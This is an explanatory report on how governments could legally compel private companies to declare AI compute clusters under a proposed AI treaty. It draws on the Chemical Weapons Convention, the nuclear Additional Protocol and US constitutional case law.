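# National laws requiring private operators to declare compute clusters under an AI treaty

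## What an AI compute treaty would ask states to declare

An AI compute treaty is a proposed international agreement in which governments would limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence by tracking the computer chips it depends on. ("Compute" means computing power.) No such treaty was in force in early December 2026. Most of the several existing drafts would have each government report where the large collections of AI chips on its territory are. Private companies own most of those chips, so a government that signed would first need a domestic law requiring the companies to give it this information.

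### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, running many operations at once. Training an AI system means adjusting its internal numerical settings until it performs well. Training the largest systems takes so many operations that developers spread the work over thousands of chips, linked by fast connections because they constantly exchange partial results. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips close enough together, or networked well enough, to work on one task. A data center is the building that supplies the power and cooling, and it can hold several clusters as well as ordinary servers not used for AI.

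Chip models differ in speed, so drafters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit (half-precision) numbers. A faster chip counts as more than one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight treaty and verification proposals, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

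*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they chose to limit computation, which people can measure. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts runs above 10^22 under supervision.

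Chips are also convenient to count because they are expensive, specialized and, unlike software, dependent on very few firms. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce all the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need.

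Counting chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, as the drafters admit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that now takes a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 370 in three years. A register designed for today's large clusters would gradually stop covering the ones that matter, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. The line between AI chips and other advanced chips is also unclear, and the draft leaves the exact definition to an unwritten annex.

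### The register in MIRI's Article V

Article V of the draft contains the main duty to declare. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state party (a state bound by the treaty) would submit a register of its clusters to the treaty body, the international organization that receives and checks such reports. The duty covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a very low bar. For all the AI chips in those clusters the register must give:

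- the location
- the type of chip
- the quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where they exist
- the interconnects, meaning the network links that join the chips

States would send an updated register at least every 90 days.

The chip type and quantity together give the cluster's capacity, and inspectors need the location to find it. Inspectors could use serial numbers to match a chip in a server hall to factory records, which matters because Article VI would have the treaty body track new chips from fabrication to installation. The interconnects indicate how large a job the chips could share. A thousand chips can train one large model together if the links between them are fast, but are far less useful for this if the links are slow.

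The list does not include the owner of the chips, the company that runs them or the customers who rent them. A treaty body interested in hardware may not need those names, but a government needs them to know whom to send the form to and whom to pursue if no one responds. National reporting forms would probably have to require more information than the treaty does.

Between updates, Article V would also require a state to notify the treaty body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, whether across a border or within the country. The transfer could not go ahead until the treaty body approved it, except in an emergency, when the state would report it as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty body had arranged for someone to certify their destruction. The transfer rule, read literally, has no minimum size, so it would cover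 even a single faulty chip sent for repair. For an operator with a hundred thousand chips, that could mean constant notices, and negotiators would presumably add a minimum.

Separately from these hardware declarations, Article IV requires a state to report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and to hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation.

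The two duties depend on each other. A cluster of about 260 H100-equivalents, which is small by industry standards, would reach the draft's absolute ceiling of 10^24 operations after running at half speed for 90 days. A company could therefore start and finish a forbidden run between two updates of the register, and both updates would be accurate. To catch such a run, the draft relies on monitoring of the chips themselves and on inspectors, who use the register to find the right buildings.

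### From company to state, and from state to treaty body

Article V places every duty on "each Party", meaning a government, so companies have no duties to the treaty body. The information comes from companies, however, and reaches the treaty body in two steps. First, the company that the law makes responsible (the declarant) files a declaration with a government office (the national authority). The national authority then checks the declarations, compiles them into the national register and sends the register to the treaty body. The treaty governs the second step, while the first depends on implementing legislation, the domestic law by which a state makes its own residents and companies do what a treaty requires.

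Older arms treaties mostly did not need national laws compelling private owners to report, because the weapons they covered belonged to the state. Scher and colleagues point to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, and to the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Under the MIRI draft, large data centers and their chips could stay where they are and in private hands. Only smaller groups of chips might have to move into a monitored facility, and their owners would then use them remotely. For private industry, the drafters mainly cite the 1998 US law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention.

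The drafters say, without arguing the point, that states "can legally require reporting" of such clusters. They list this among a government's tools for finding chips, along with sales records, interviews with data-center technicians and police investigations. Koopmanschap and Barten set legal questions aside and list this as a limitation of their paper, noting that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than technical limits".

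The draft sets no deadline for companies, but its 120-day deadline for states implies one. If the national authority needs 30 days to check and compile what it receives, companies would have 90 days to file, provided that the law, the forms and the office all existed on the day the treaty took effect. A state that began drafting its legislation that day would almost certainly miss the deadline. Smaller clusters would also have to be moved into declared facilities within the same 120 days, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge could take longer than locating the large ones. They suggest a staggered alternative that would cover data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the following 30, but note that a slower schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

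The register would depend more on companies' declarations for small clusters than for large ones, which outsiders can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, mainly by satellite, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. Below that, detection quickly becomes harder. They cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software classified satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Only four fell below, so the test proves little on its own, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Still, the draft's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, and across most of the range between 16 and 10,000 a foreign government would have little chance of noticing a missing entry, so the register would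 be about as accurate as the declarations companies had made to their own governments.

Sales records narrow the gap somewhat. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributable to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish its location, though, and Epoch's separate catalog of data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips. Owners required to file a declaration could easily supply the addresses.

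### What other proposals would have states declare

MIRI's register is unusually detailed, but similar registers are common. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include reporting on how their owners use them. Two of the others, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), are close to MIRI's design. Both combine a location registry with reports on use and attach them to a licensing system. Miotti's size threshold is 10^17 operations a second and Aguirre's is 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents if both mean half-precision operations. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), includes a location registry and inspections of chip factories but no reports on use, and it leaves the size threshold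 open.

A proposal is counted in this tally if it contains at least one policy of the kind, so the tally does not show whether the seven registries would record the same information or who would have to provide it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places such international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and identifies a common weakness: they depend on technology that is not ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. This criticism applies much more to verifying how chips are used than to declaring them. Listing chips by address and serial number requires no new technology, only someone with a legal duty to do it, so it is one of the few parts of these schemes that a government could start on now.

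### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these drafts propose. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, the nuclear statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

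In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a forum on AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House text in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

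The US-China terms on AI announced in September and November include no verification mechanism and no declaration of clusters. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. The written statements from the talks do not mention that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"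 of AI.

Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is domestic and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards inside each company, an internal oversight team, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. None involves telling the government where a company's chips are. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, whose companies are two of the largest cloud providers (firms that rent out the use of their computers), attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

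MIRI sketches a path to its treaty in stages. The United States and China would first track AI hardware at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most powerful systems. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the terms that the two governments have announced do not include the domestic tracking that MIRI puts first.

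## How chemical and nuclear treaties get declarations from private companies

Governments have been collecting treaty declarations from private companies for almost thirty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 29, 1997, bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states and requires each state to report every year on its civilian chemical plants, most of which belong to companies. A nuclear agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires similar reports on firms that make equipment for the nuclear industry. Under both agreements, as in MIRI's draft, companies report to their government, which then reports to the treaty body.

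Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the chemical treaty, as well as the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The chemical precedent is real, but it took much longer to set up than their draft would allow.

### The national authority, the regulator and the treaty body

A national authority is a country's point of contact with the treaty body, which for chemicals is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A regulator is a domestic office with the legal power to write rules for companies, issue the forms and pursue firms that don't reply. One office can do both jobs.

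The United States splits the work of carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention between two agencies. The State Department is the national authority and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, deals with the chemical companies. Britain gives both jobs to one team at its energy ministry, which contacts about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). India has a separate office for this work.

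Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. State Department deals with the treaty body, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects declarations from companies. The same split would make sense for an AI treaty. Diplomats know how to negotiate with a treaty body, but they have no list of who owns servers. The Bureau already licenses exports of advanced AI chips and would be the obvious office to send out the declaration forms.

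### Articles VI and VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals that have peaceful uses. Companies may make and trade them for permitted purposes, and each state must take the measures necessary to restrict them to those purposes. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide by VERTIC, a London nonprofit that helps governments write treaty legislation, notes that this duty applies in the state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Article VI also requires each state to submit an initial declaration and then annual ones, and to give inspectors access. The Verification Annex sets the threshold quantities, deadlines and contents for declarations.

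Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The state must make violations a crime, including those its nationals commit abroad. It must also set up a national authority and tell the OPCW what legislation it has passed. The OPCW gives legislators a checklist of the clauses an implementing law needs, with the treaty paragraph that each one implements.

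As in MIRI's draft, both articles place the duties on the state rather than on companies. The treaty leaves each state to decide, through its "constitutional processes", how to get figures from companies.

### A chemical plant's year

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth group, discrete organic chemicals, covers most other carbon compounds. The obligations depend on the group and on how much a site handles in a calendar year. The thresholds below come from the Verification Annex, and the counts are for the end of 2024 and come from the OPCW (2025).

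| Group | Example | A site must declare above | Declared sites | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin | 100 grams for most permitted uses | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, by chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

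An imaginary ink factory in Ohio that used 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025 would have to declare it, because the threshold is one tonne. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. The factory would still have to declare if it had stopped using the solvent two years ago, because the Annex counts any of the previous three calendar years as well as the year ahead. The rule covers producing the chemical, processing it (mixing it into ink, for example) and consuming it (converting it into another chemical by a reaction). For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production triggers a site declaration, so a factory that merely buys phosgene doesn't declare its site.

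The factory has until the end of February 2026 to report on 2025. It files with the Bureau of Industry and Security, usually online. The declaration gives the site's name and address, the company that owns or operates it, the quantities and the purposes. MIRI's register would leave out the owner or operator. If the company later finds a mistake, it has to file an amendment.

Commerce then has about a month to check the filings, return those that the rules didn't require, and forward the rest as part of the American national declaration. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security guide for companies, it forwards declarations individually and adds reports together. The state's deadline is March 31, 90 days after the end of the year. The United States sent most of its 2024 figures on March 28, 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and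 2025* (2026).

In early September the factory files another declaration, stating how much thiodiglycol it expects to use in 2027. The United States must get its forecast to the OPCW at least 60 days before 2027 begins.

The factory can be inspected because it uses more than 10 tonnes of the chemical, the higher threshold that applies to inspections of this kind of Schedule 2 site. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the chemical goes where the company says it goes. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice. In 2024, an average Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector-days (for example, four inspectors for four or five days), and the OPCW inspected about one in five of the eligible sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit the Ohio factory every five or six years.

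A British factory would follow nearly the same steps through one office. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with the relevant chemicals to give the government the information it requests. They enter it in a secure database, and the office passes it to the OPCW. Britain sent its 2024 figures on March 18, 2025.

Compiling a national total takes a lot of work. Besides reporting on individual sites, a state must give the OPCW its overall production and trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including what small users handle. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports. In 2025, 253 organizations there filed figures for the national total, while 66 filed as producers of discrete organic chemicals, nine for Schedule 2 and none for Schedule 3. A government that wanted to know all the AI computing capacity on its territory, not just the capacity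 in declared clusters, would likewise have to question many owners too small for the register.

### The American delay

The Chemical Weapons Convention required initial declarations within 30 days of taking effect, which meant late May 1997. The United States declared its military stockpile on time because the government owned it. It declared no private plants, because no law yet required companies to report.

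In 1996, Britain passed an act to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1997, 132 British organizations filed declarations for discrete organic chemicals, 11 for Schedule 3 and nine for Schedule 2.

The U.S. Senate consented to the treaty on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect, and passed an implementing bill that May. The House then attached the bill to unrelated sanctions on companies helping Iran's missile program, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The chemical provisions became law on October 21, 1998, as part of a large spending act. They required companies to file reports, set fines for failing to file, and restricted disclosure of the reports' contents.

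The United States still needed regulations to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive order in June 1999 divided the work among federal departments, and the Commerce Department published its rule for industry on December 30, 1999. Companies submitted their first declarations in 2000, and inspections of American commercial plants began the same year.

| Step | Date | Days after the treaty took effect |
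|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | April 29, 1997 | 0 |
| Initial declarations due | May 29, 1997 | 30 |
| Implementing act | October 21, 1998 | 540 |
| Commerce regulations | December 30, 1999 | 975 |
| First industry declarations | 2000 | over 1,000 |

MIRI's draft treaty would give states 120 days. The 1998 act shows that Congress can make private companies report under an arms treaty, but it is poor evidence that Congress can do so in four months. More than half of the delay was unrelated to writing rules, and Congress might move faster if it were frightened by AI than it did while arguing about Iran. Even so, the Commerce Department needed 14 months after the act to produce the regulations, although the industry had known for years what the treaty would require.

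The harm from the delay is hard to measure in money, but the clearest part was unfairness between competitors. In 1998 and 1999 the OPCW carried out nine inspections of British Schedule 2 and 3 sites. It could not inspect any commercial plants in the United States, which had one of the largest chemical industries in the world, because the American government had not declared any. For about three years the United States was also in breach of a treaty it was urging other countries to join.

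A 32-month gap like that would do far more damage under an AI treaty. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China trusting each other's registers. China would be unlikely to open its clusters to inspection and limits while it waited for Congress and the Commerce Department, and the United States wouldn't accept a similar delay from China either.

The Senate also attached conditions to its consent. Condition 9 requires the president to certify every year whether the treaty harms the legitimate business of chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. To prepare the certification for 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) asked companies to comment on how the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals had affected them. The U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* also requires a yearly report to Congress that names each company that files data. AI firms would probably ask for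 something like Condition 9, and it would be a small concession.

### How complete and accurate the declarations are

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The OPCW inspected about 4% of the eligible sites that year, carrying out 200 industry inspections, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. At their 2024 rate, ordinary organic-chemical plants would each be inspected once every 32 years. The American share of the filing burden is modest, at about 725 businesses, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance*, a summary of a Commerce notice.

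Honest mistakes are common, even after more than 25 years of practice. Inspectors found no "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a doubt about whether a state is complying, in any of the 200 inspections. But in 108 of them they recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and in 11 they found an issue that needed further attention. Three times, they traveled to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection because someone had filled in the declaration wrongly.

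Many states also file late. By the deadline of March 31, 2026, 72 had sent their declarations for 2025. Of the 101 states that eventually filed for 2024, 76 met the deadline, so about a quarter were late. Some missed it by a day or two, but Kuwait's declaration arrived on March 30, 2026, almost a year late.

Late declarations matter little for a chemical plant, because the facility will still be there next month. A compute register that states had to update every 90 days would create at least four deadlines a year, and the information in each section would go out of date faster than details of a chemical plant. If a quarter of states missed each deadline, the treaty body would be working from old data for much of the year.

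### The Additional Protocol and private nuclear firms

The Additional Protocol supplements a state's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The older agreements mainly track uranium and plutonium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol under which states also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as research on uranium enrichment and the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

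The United States signed its version of the protocol in June 1998, and this time it put its domestic law in place before bringing the protocol into force. The Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, Commerce published its regulations in October 2008, and the protocol entered into force on January 6, 2009. The process took ten and a half years, but this order meant the United States was never in breach for lack of a domestic law.

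The act authorizes the president to choose agencies, which then write regulations requiring records and reports. It doesn't list who must file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles companies that hold its licenses, and the Departments of Energy and Defense are responsible for their own sites. Other private firms come under the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles the chemical treaty. The bureau's *FY 2023 Annual Report* covers both treaties under the heading of treaty compliance.

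A machine shop that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges has to report to the US Commerce Department, even if it has never held a nuclear license or touched uranium. This is the closest thing in American law to a rule requiring data-center companies to declare their hardware. Rotor tubes, like racks of AI chips, matter only because of what someone could later do with them.

The protocol requires a state to make only "every reasonable effort" to supply information about private research on enrichment or reprocessing that it neither funds nor controls, but the American regulations made companies report this research. Under MIRI's draft, states would similarly make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips outside declared clusters, and a government could also make that a firm duty in domestic law.

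The United States kept the right to withhold activities of direct national security significance, so agencies had to review the list before it left the country. The president then had to give the list to Congress 60 days before sending it to the IAEA. The protocol allows 180 days for a first declaration, which left time for both reviews. If Congress insisted on the same review under MIRI's 120-day deadline, companies and agencies would have 60 days to do everything else. The American and Chinese governments would probably both want to exclude military clusters too, and that would leave a much bigger gap in a compute register than in a list of nuclear workshops.

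### Where chips differ from chemicals

The best chemical counterpart to an AI cluster is the ordinary organic-chemical plant. States declare these plants to identify facilities capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, according to the US Commerce Department's notice for its 1999 rule (Federal Register, 1999). A declaration does not imply that a particular plant is under suspicion. Such plants make up 84% of all declared facilities and have the least demanding form, which covers little more than the site's details and a production range. American plants with no changes to report can simply certify that. A register that listed clusters by capability, without requiring operators to report how they used them, would therefore have a well-established precedent.

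The analogy between chemical and cluster declarations first fails over what they measure. A chemical declaration covers a year's flow in tonnes, which is fixed once the year ends, while a cluster register records the stock of chips on a particular day. A company could hold 5,000 chips for eleven weeks, ship most of them elsewhere before the count, and truthfully declare 500. A rule modelled on the chemical treaty's three-year look-back could address this by having companies report the largest capacity they had at a site at any time since the last declaration. Moving chips away briefly before the count would then not lower the declared figure.

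Tracking movement is a bigger problem. The chemical treaty tracks international trade in scheduled chemicals, with discouraging results. States reported 807 transfers above the declaration threshold for 2023, and in 567 of them (70%) the exporting country's declaration didn't match the importing country's. Some mismatch is expected when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, or when the two countries count a mixture differently, but these are annual totals, and the governments have had decades to agree on a method.

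The chemical treaty requires advance notice of each transfer only for Schedule 1 chemicals, while MIRI's Article V would require it for every transfer of chips. States reported 29 Schedule 1 transfers in 2023, far fewer than they would have to report with a register of millions of chips.

Many chips carry serial numbers, which makes them easier to track than drums of a chemical such as thiodiglycol. A chip register could use those numbers in a system modeled on nuclear accounting. When a licensed American facility ships enriched uranium or plutonium, the shipper and the receiver each complete the same numbered transaction form, and a national database compares the two. With a similar register for chips, regulators could detect a missing delivery within days, but it would cost companies more than an annual declaration like those required for chemicals.

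Renting out compute has a precedent in the chemical industry, where companies often process materials that belong to a customer. Under this arrangement, known as toll manufacturing, the site that does the work declares it, whoever owns the materials. The operator of such a plant knows what it is making, but a cloud provider often doesn't know what its customers are computing, and a landlord who rents out floor space may not even know which chips are in the racks. The chemical rule suggests starting with the site but doesn't settle which company there should file the declaration.

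A cluster's use can change much faster than a chemical plant's. Adapting a plant to make something else usually means changing equipment and cleaning lines, and it leaves residues that inspectors can test for, as they did at six industrial sites in 2024. An operator can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model in hours by starting different software, and nothing in the building looks different afterwards. An annual forecast like the one the Ohio factory files in September would be nearly useless for a cluster, since few operators know what their chips will be running next week, let alone in a year. This limits what a declaration can do more than it limits a state's ability to require one. The address, chip count and network links stay true when the workload changes, but to track use, a treaty would need something like the report before each large training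 run in MIRI's Article IV.

The declarants would also be different. Chemical companies already had staff who dealt with safety and environmental regulators, and those staff could handle treaty declarations too. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is the capacity of two standard eight-chip servers, so the declarants just above it would probably include university departments, hospitals, banks and small start-ups. Some would not know that a treaty applied to them. Britain's experience with universities and small users suggests that a government can reach such people, but only by contacting them one by one.

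The chemical industry had a commercial reason to cooperate. American chemical makers lobbied for the treaty in 1997, partly because it bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and they would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. MIRI's Article VI might create a similar incentive, since no member could sell AI chips without the treaty body's authorization. Companies that need to buy chips would have this incentive, but Nvidia, which sells them, would have much less to gain.

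## The legal power to make a private operator report

A company that gains nothing from a compute treaty will report its chips only if domestic law requires it to. Legislation implementing a compute register would have to specify which clusters must be declared, who files, which office can write the rules and demand information, who may see that information, and the penalty for not reporting. Much of this would have to be new, but an existing statute may already give the government power to demand the information. In that case, the government can start with a regulation and seek legislation later. The United States tried this in 2024.

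Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead their agreement, so the laws of those two countries matter most here.

### Why a treaty alone binds no company

A treaty is a promise between governments. Countries differ on whether the promise becomes part of their own law once they ratify it.

Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone apply directly, without an implementing statute, and override conflicting Dutch statutes. Article V of the MIRI draft would probably still not bind a Dutch data-center owner, because it requires governments to submit a register but doesn't specify who must give them the information. The Dutch parliament passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, even though the constitution allows some treaty provisions to apply directly.

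Britain is at the other extreme. Ministers can sign and ratify a treaty, but it changes nobody's legal duties until Parliament passes an act. The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in its 2017 *Miller* judgment on leaving the European Union.

The United States is somewhere in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which courts can apply directly like a statute, from non-self-executing ones. The latter bind the country internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress legislates.

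*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading modern case. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the police had never told him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that neither the ruling nor the instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. Under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. It also held that the president could not turn that promise into domestic law by himself.

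Article V of the MIRI draft is also a promise about what governments will do, so an American court would almost certainly treat it as non-self-executing. The president would then need a statute, in addition to the ratified treaty, to order data-center owners to file declarations.

Imposing a treaty duty on "every person who possesses a cluster" would do little to avoid the problem in the United States. The Senate often consents to treaties on condition that they are not self-executing, and American lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a crime without an act of Congress. Without one, operators would have a duty to file but face no criminal penalty for ignoring it.

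### The argument that Congress can compel declarations

No court has ruled on a compulsory register of AI chips, so what follows is an argument from older cases. It has five premises:

1. The president, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, can make a treaty that limits AI hardware and requires a register of it.
2. Congress can pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.
3. Congress can also regulate compute clusters as part of interstate and foreign commerce, whether or not a treaty exists.
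4. If Congress can regulate an industry, it can make the industry report, as long as the demand respects the Bill of Rights.
5. A demand for a cluster's address, owner, chip count and network links does respect it.

If these premises are true, Congress can compel the declarations under either the treaty power or the commerce power alone, so an opponent would have to show that neither is enough.

The authority for using the treaty power is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but two federal courts struck it down on the ground that the birds belonged to the states. The United States then signed a bird treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a similar law to carry it out. Missouri sued. The Supreme Court upheld the new law by seven to two, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute that implemented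 it. Limits on a rival power's technology are a more conventional subject for a treaty than the protection of birds.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) made that authority look less secure. Carol Anne Bond smeared irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and all nine justices ruled for her. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that the act did not cover her conduct, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons offense. The other three thought that the act did cover her, and would have ruled the charge unconstitutional. Two of those three, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, rejected the reasoning of *Holland* outright.

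*Holland* remains good law, though at least two justices are on record against it. Requiring operators to declare AI clusters is very different from prosecuting Bond for putting chemicals on a doorknob, because the size and location of clusters would be the treaty's subject. Congress should write the threshold and the list of declarants into the statute in plain words, so that a court cannot interpret it to exclude small owners.

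The commerce power is the safer basis. Data centers sell their services across state lines, and their chips mostly come from Taiwan. A university that bought 16 chips for its own researchers and sells nothing is a harder case, but *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) covers it reasonably well. The Court let Congress forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own use, because all the home growers together would affect the national market. Privately owned chips affect the market for rented computing in the same way. Two cases that limit the commerce power would not help the university much. *United States v. Lopez* (1995) struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, which is not an economic activity, but the university spent half a million dollars on processors. In the 2012 health insurance case, five justices agreed that Congress cannot use the commerce power to force people into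 a market, but the university has already bought its chips.

In *Bond*, the prosecutors gave up the commerce argument early, so they could defend the statute only under the treaty power. A compute statute should cite both the commerce and treaty powers and include findings on how the chip market crosses borders.

State universities and agencies own clusters too. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal privacy law that covered states as owners of drivers' records. Congress could likewise make a state university file the same form as any other owner. But it cannot order state officials to run a federal program, so it could not make them collect the forms.

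### Searches, speech and property

An operator challenging the duty would turn to the Bill of Rights, beginning with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Courts have generally allowed reporting requirements under that amendment. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an earlier order. The Court's test is easy to meet: the agency must have the authority to ask, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. In 1974 the Court also rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a rule requiring them to report large cash transactions. A form asking for a cluster's address, chip count and network type would pass the *Morton Salt* test.

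Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Supreme Court struck this down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because a hotel had no chance to take an objection to a neutral official before being punished for refusing. A compute statute could avoid this problem by letting an operator contest a demand before any fine begins to run. The Court has also required a warrant for most unannounced inspections of business premises, so inspectors would usually need one if an operator turned them away.

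Individuals, unlike companies, can also invoke the right not to incriminate themselves. This defense could apply if a law both banned clusters above a certain size and required their owners to register them. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction over an unregistered short-barreled shotgun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then rewrote the gun law to stop prosecutors from using registration details against the person who supplied them, and the Court accepted the new version in 1971. Few individuals would reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips, which cost roughly $500,000, but the same protection would be easy to add to a cluster law.

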